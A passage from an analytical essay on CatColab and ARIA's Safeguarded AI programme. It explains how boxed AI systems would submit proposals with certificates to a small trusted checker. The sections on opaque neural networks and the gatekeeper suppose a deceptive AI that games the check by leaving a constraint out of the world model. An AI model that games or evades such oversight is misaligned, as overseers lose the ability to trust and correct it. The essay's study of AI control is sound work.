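Version 0.4, from January 2026, added Petri nets with three analyses, described in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026). The epidemic above shows how they differ:

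- The deterministic simulation solves the mass-action equations. With the numbers above, infections peak at about 480.
- The stochastic simulation treats each infection and recovery as a chance event. If the epidemic starts with one infected person instead of ten, there is about a one in six chance that this person recovers before infecting anybody, and the epidemic ends there. The deterministic simulation can't show this.
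- The reachability check asks whether the net can get from a starting state to some other state, however unlikely. All 1,000 people could be infected at once, if every infection came before any recovery. No sequence of events could infect 1,001, because neither transition changes the total.

The reachability check is the most relevant to safety, because a modeller can ask whether a forbidden state is possible at all.

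The same release introduced a feature called "Instantiate", which puts a copy of an existing model inside a new one. The developers start with a general model of predators and prey, in which more prey means more predators and more predators means less prey. They use it twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and the two copies share the rabbits. The resulting diagram shows the direction of each influence but has no numbers, so it can't be used to predict whether the foxes will starve.

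In that release, Instantiate worked only for what the developers call discrete theories, which are roughly logics in which every arrow goes from one thing to one other thing. Petri nets did not qualify because their transitions can have several inputs. CatColab therefore could not yet join a Petri net for infection to one for recovery, something AlgebraicJulia had done years before.

Topos removed this limit over two releases. Version 0.5, in March 2026, let users glue Petri nets together, and version 0.6, in June, did the same for stock-and-flow diagrams. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that every logic in CatColab can now join models by sharing variables. It does not mention the input-output wiring that connected the tank to its controller, or the kind of certificates Capucci and Myers define. The new link to AlgebraicJulia was still a proof of concept that ran only one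 analysis, and the developers listed physics simulations as future work. Topos's blog had no post about a further release by late November.

Baez notes that CatColab uses double categories for a different purpose from DOTS. In *Applied Category Theory for Modeling*, he adds that Topos is now building ideas from DOTS into CatColab. For now, the theorems about wiring machines together are well ahead of the software.

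### Rebuilding somebody else's model

In January 2026, Tim Hosgood, one of CatColab's developers, ran a workshop with Nina Fefferman and Mary Lou Zeeman, who had helped to write a published model of how the immune system responds to a respiratory virus. In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) gives a candid account of rebuilding that model's six differential equations as a diagram.

In the equations, infected cells die, produce virus, and produce interferon (a protein that helps to fight viruses), all at rates proportional to the number of infected cells. Hosgood found that several diagrams give exactly these equations. In one, a single process destroys the cell and releases the virus and the interferon. In another, these are three separate processes. An immunologist might have a firm opinion about which is right, but someone reading only the equations would have no reason to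 ask. Choosing between the diagrams is an example of what Topos researchers mean by making assumptions explicit.

Hosgood also lists the mistakes he made by hand, such as drawing arrows in the wrong direction, swapping labels and leaving out terms. He says he often goes wrong when turning a diagram into equations. On one of his slides, the signs for infection are reversed, apparently by accident, so that infection increases the virus and the healthy cells and reduces the infected cells. Software that generates the equations from the diagram would prevent that mistake, although an arrow drawn backwards would still produce wrong equations. His final diagram has two warning signs marking where the published equations didn't fit the rules he was using.

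### CatColab with a language model

The airline example in the ARIA SgAI Notebook is the clearest published use of CatColab with large language models. The CatColab team, whose work ARIA funds, first asked the LLM for only a loose description of the three tables, with every column stored as text. They then tightened the description in stages, turning some columns into numbers or true-or-false values and requiring every ticket to have at least one direction of travel and every direction to have at least one flight. The type checker tested each change against the data.

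The checker is an ordinary program, so persuasion can't make it accept a bad row. But it can't check every choice. The data record true and false as 1 and 0, which would also pass as whole numbers, and the team acknowledge that the person or the LLM needs some common sense to tell the two apart.

The team don't say how many of the LLM's suggestions failed, or how the same LLM would have done with an ordinary database, which can also enforce many of these rules. They admit that their earlier Julia tools for such data had usability problems even for programmers. The example is fairly indirect evidence about AI safety, because the LLM was helping to describe a set of tables, whereas Fong's argument is about AI that acts in the world.

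### Evidence from users

In July 2025, Osgood and four students held a workshop on the causes of homelessness in Saskatoon, Canada. Most of the participants had been homeless in recent years. Osgood (2025) reports in *CatColab for Model Building* that two teams spent up to two hours drawing diagrams of causes and effects, choosing the variables and links themselves. His lab planned to use CatColab afterwards to combine the diagrams and find feedback loops in them. Osgood calls this "a great testimonial to the power of CatColab", but he wrote that before his lab had done this later work. The workshop shows that people without technical training can build this kind of diagram, but they could also have built it on a whiteboard.

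A month earlier, Baez (2025) had announced in *ACT for Public Health* a set of example diagrams that students in the same lab had built in CatColab. This is real use, but by a group that was already helping to develop Topos's software. *Visualizing a Platform for Live World Models* presents an AI-assisted modelling prototype whose developers drew on Topos's methods, but it does not show them using CatColab.

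A limited search found no user studies or comparisons with conventional modelling tools. Baez lists several advantages over traditional software, including that it is easier to combine models and subdivide populations, but he doesn't test them. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), by StockFlow's developers, adds that the approach can make large models run much faster. Modellers have established alternatives, such as NetLogo for simulating individual agents and a standard file format for exchanging models in biology. Libkind and colleagues say that such tools often lack a good way to build large models from smaller ones, but they don't test both kinds of software on the same task.

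It would not be hard to have two groups of epidemiologists make the same changes to the same model, one using StockFlow and the other its usual software, and record the hours and mistakes. To test the claim about AI, researchers would need an AI system to propose actions, some of them harmful, and would then count how many of the harmful ones got past a check against a CatColab model and how many got past ordinary testing.

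## What the Safeguarded AI programme shows, and the objections to it

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Topos receives only part of the money, but the programme is the closest thing to a trial of Fong's argument, because it pays people to build the models, tools and checks he describes.

### The workflow

The software engineer David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, designed it for what he calls "the critical period in the middle" (quoted by Baez in the comments on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*). In this period, AI systems are too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let talk to people, but not yet too clever to contain. People would keep such a system in a box, give it a precisely defined engineering job, and let out only the answers that pass a check.

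1. People write a world model and a specification, probably with help from AI.
2. The AI looks for a solution, such as a controller for a power grid, and for a certificate that the solution meets the specification in the model.
3. A checker accepts or rejects the certificate. The checker is a small, ordinary program, and people have to trust it but not the AI.

Suppose an AI proposes a rule for ordering a hospital's supply of a drug. In the world model, this rule makes the stock rise by one box a day with probability 2/3 and fall by one box with probability 1/3. The specification says that, starting from eight boxes, the chance of ever running out must be at most 1%. The AI's certificate is the formula w(x) = (1/2)^x, where x is the number of boxes. The checker confirms that w is never negative, that it equals 1 when the shelf is empty, and that its expected value tomorrow is no higher than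 its value today:

2/3 × (1/2)^(x+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(x−1) = (1/2)^x

Every future in which the shelf empties contributes a 1 to the average value of w, and that average can't rise above its starting value, w(8) = 1/256. The chance of running out is therefore at most 1/256, or about 0.4%, and the checker accepts. Mathematicians call a quantity like w a supermartingale. One of ARIA's theory projects, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, studies certificates of this kind.

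Now suppose somebody adds a storeroom limit of ten boxes to the model. When the storeroom is full, the stock can only stay at ten or fall to nine, so the expected value of w goes up by a third and the checker rejects the certificate. The rejection is correct, because with this limit the hospital is certain to run out eventually. The same formula still supports a weaker claim: on average w can rise by at most 1/3072 a day, so the chance of running out in the first 18 days is at most 1/256 + 18/3072, which is just under 1%.

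A certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check. Nora Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, relies on this difference. AI systems search for the certificate, which may include training a neural network to serve as one, and the checker stays small. Ammann also wants monitors that compare the running system with the model, and backup controllers that can take over.

### Topos's part

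Myers leads the main Topos project, "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", with Libkind, Spivak, Owen Lynch and James Fairbanks. According to *Category Theorists in AI*, Myers, Libkind and Lynch wrote the proposal in Berkeley and moved to the UK once ARIA had funded it. The project aims to help experts and stakeholders build models together, and also covers formal verification and data formats for storing the models.

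Topos's influence extends beyond one project. Sophie Libkind and Myers lead the whole theory area and coordinate its work on a framework based on DOTS, according to Libkind's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Capucci's separate project on the logic of specifications builds on the same theory. ARIA also supports CatColab.

The theory grants are fairly small. The University of Oxford reported receiving £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three of them. ARIA planned to spend £14.2 million across three to six teams on the software platform and the tools for working with it, and to decide after a year whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

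### What ARIA changed

Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA rewrote much of the plan.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and theory | Languages for world models, specifications and certificates | The same, with a wider scope and the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI for the workflow | Cancelled |
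| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA had meant the machine-learning money to produce AI that could carry out the workflow, but he now expected commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they did. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well, since AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems.

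ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and moved to cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

The move to cybersecurity takes the programme further from Fong's example of a power grid, which brings together experts who describe the world in different ways. A firewall is mostly software, and the people who verify it already share much of their vocabulary. ARIA is still pursuing physical applications. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, and Ammann hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the first results will probably come from cybersecurity,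 where Topos's tools are least necessary.

Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that the programme had changed again, with Dalrymple releasing all but a few of the teams from the main project. Many teams had been designing formalisms, and Myers was going to integrate them all, which Baez thought would be "a huge job". The project kept DOTS, some example applications, and a "categorical core", software for programming with ideas from category theory. Hadzihasanovic, who had told Wolchover about modellers' impatience with new foundations, was among those expected to build the core.

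Most of the teams seem to have kept their grants. Of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists, 15 are active and seven have closed. When Ammann took over, ARIA said that the contracts for tools and theory would not change. The two accounts are consistent if the teams continued their own research but no longer had to make it fit a common framework.

If so, this is a small piece of evidence against Topos's claim that category theory helps people combine different formalisms. The formalisms came from mathematicians and computer scientists, many of them category theorists, who had a common funder and met regularly, yet the programme gave up on integrating most of them. A shortage of time could explain this as well as a fault in the theory could, but domain experts who don't know category theory will be harder to bring together.

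Baez also wrote that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were supposed to finish a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. A search in early December found no published copy. Recent posts on the Topos Institute blog did not announce one, and ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a "dissertation-length" definition of the languages as an intended output. A draft may well be circulating privately. Until the account is public, outsiders can't judge whether the theory covers what the workflow needs.

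### What ARIA's support is worth

Ammann calls categorical foundations a "bet". Engineers use differential equations, Petri nets, circuit diagrams and many other modelling languages, and she argues that committing to any one of them would rule out applications too early. Category theory treats many of these languages as diagrams of related objects, so a single framework might hold them all. Her most ambitious comparison is with the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. But the relational model earned its reputation through the databases people built on it, and categorical foundations have no equivalent yet.

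Dalrymple knew the work more closely than outsiders do, and he kept DOTS while releasing other teams. This suggests that he thinks the mathematics is good and suits the programme. However, he was already very interested in category theory when he chose the projects, and a funder can reasonably back a long shot if the reward would be large enough. ARIA's public explanations of its decisions don't mention any trial in which an AI made dangerous proposals and the checker caught them. The funding is therefore evidence of what some well-informed people expect, but it can't show that the workflow makes AI safer.

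The cybersecurity work should produce better evidence. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, and a separate red team will attack each system. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. HACMS, a DARPA programme, is an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that carried people. The programme used seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers wrote their proofs in a general-purpose proof assistant. Similar success at ARIA would support formal verification, but it would support category theory only if the teams used it.

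### Dual use

Baez has stayed out of the programme, although it uses mathematics that he helped to invent. He worries that category theory is so flexible that people can use work done for one purpose for a different one. His own work on joining systems, which his collaborators use in epidemic models, also helped inspire DOTS. A reader of *Safeguarded AI Meeting* replied that people who aim at safety are at least more likely to achieve it than people who aim at more powerful AI. Baez agreed, but said that category theorists could also avoid AI altogether and work on epidemics or measures of biodiversity.

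Capucci answered that category theorists work too abstractly to rule out harmful applications. He thinks that withdrawing to an ivory tower would waste the privileges and resources society has given them, so they should encourage good applications and be politically active. He describes the programme as "next-gen control theory" and expects it to help with problems such as balancing electricity grids. This is a decent reason for taking part, but Capucci accepts Baez's premise, and political activity is a weak safeguard against the misuse of software that anyone can download.

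Three months later, Dalrymple described a more specific way the work could make AI more powerful. ARIA will release the toolkit as open source, and he hopes AI companies will train their next models on it. A proof checker's feedback is hard to game because a program has to be correct in every case, not only the tested ones. Dalrymple calls this "a win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. Those models might also be better at other kinds of difficult reasoning, some of them dangerous. Because benefiting AI companies is part of the plan, people who share Baez's worry can object to the plan itself, not only to its possible misuse.

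### Opaque neural networks

Another reader complained that the programme seemed to accept neural networks as black boxes and merely filter their output. He argued that networks can be deceptive, so real control would need a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple is deliberately agnostic about how powerful AI will work, and is designing the box, not "the genie".

Baez is right about the check itself, because whether the hospital's certificate is valid doesn't depend on how it was produced. But AI will also help to write the models and specifications that the check relies on. A system that had learned to get its ordering rules approved could leave the ten-box limit out of the model. The checker would accept the result, and nothing in the model would reveal the omission.

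ARIA is funding research on this problem. Ammann wants tools that show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification before they rely on it. She also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", since the benefit of using AI in the workflow depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. The workflow reduces how much people need to trust the AI, but they still need to trust it somewhat.

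### Alignment and the gatekeeper

In March 2026, Moby-Dick (2026), a user of an online forum for category theorists, argued in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* that an AI able to rewrite its own code could delete its ethical rules, and asked who was using category theory to deal with this. Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI, but said it was "not exactly about" alignment. The programme is about telling an AI exactly what to do and checking that it does that.

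This description is fair but need not be a criticism, because people can reject a bad controller without knowing what an AI is trying to do. But an AI that acts outside the workflow does not have to pass the check. Under the original plan, ARIA hoped to address this by building a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann now says that timely international agreement has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also says that progress in AI has falsified its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available.

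This is a bigger problem for the safety case than anything in the mathematics. A perfect gatekeeper for the power grid would not stop somebody from using an openly available model to attack the grid. Verified software could make the attack harder, which is why there is a new focus on cybersecurity. Making attacks harder is useful, but it is a much smaller aim than controlling what powerful AI can do.

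### Limits on formal guarantees

Some critics doubt that formal guarantees for AI are possible. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) conjectures that it would be impossible to meet a regulator's demand for uniform guarantees about certain kinds of AI behaviour. It lists the formal verification of neural networks among the methods this limit might affect, but leaves it to experts to confirm or refute this.

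Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, does set a limit of this kind. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has some interesting property of behaviour. But ARIA's workflow doesn't need such a program, because the checker considers one proposed solution with one certificate and rejects the solution if the certificate fails. It will therefore reject some safe solutions because nobody could find a proof. For an ordering rule this is a nuisance, since the hospital can keep its old rule, but it could be serious in an emergency where doing nothing is also dangerous.

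A more practical objection is that somebody has to model the relevant part of the world, including any people who might behave unexpectedly. Ammann's plan allows models with several kinds of uncertainty, and specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This would make the guarantees more realistic, but somebody would still have to justify the probabilities.

### What AI-written proofs change

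When the programme began, it was reasonable to worry that nobody could produce enough proofs. AI has made this much less of a problem. It has even produced a result in topos theory, the branch of category theory that shares the institute's name, and theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a mathematician's attempt to digest that result for human readers. The mathematician calls human understanding of mathematics "an intrinsically slow, gradual, and valuable process".

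This strengthens Topos's case in one respect. If AI can find proofs and a small program can check them, most of the remaining doubt is about whether they prove the right thing. Ammann says that trust now "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. Topos has worked on how people write and share such assumptions since before ARIA's programme existed.

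AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that this part will go well, though. The statement of a famous theorem is usually short, and mathematicians have agreed for decades on what its terms mean, whereas a model of a national power grid would be enormous, and different experts would write it differently.

It also doesn't follow that the models need category theory. Many AI-written proofs use Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant in which people can define almost any mathematical object, including a tank, a Petri net or a category. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026) describes the Specula team's tests of how well language models can model the code of real systems in TLA+, an established language for specifying systems that run many processes at once. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* recommends giving a language model a small, constrained language built on a particular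 field's concepts. This is close to the CatColab team's advice about strict rules, but it doesn't depend on category theory.

The CatColab team's best answer is that categorical tools could make a set of rules easier to change. In the ARIA SgAI Notebook, they say that SQL databases make it easy to define a set of rules but hard to alter it later, because programmers usually have to write a mixture of SQL and other code to move the data. A categorical tool could instead move the data using a map between the old and new rules, as with the airline tables. DOTS offers a similar advantage for joining systems. One could put all of this into Lean, so a team needn't choose between category theory and general tools. Topos needs to show that a team using the categorical layer combines and revises its models with fewer mistakes than a team using Lean or TLA+ without it.

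ARIA's programme may not settle this. Ammann names category theory as one of five traditions behind the planned software, along with distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers' internal representations. She also says the application teams will use "current capability", while the theory is a longer-term investment. The teams could therefore build a firewall that survives every attack without using DOTS.
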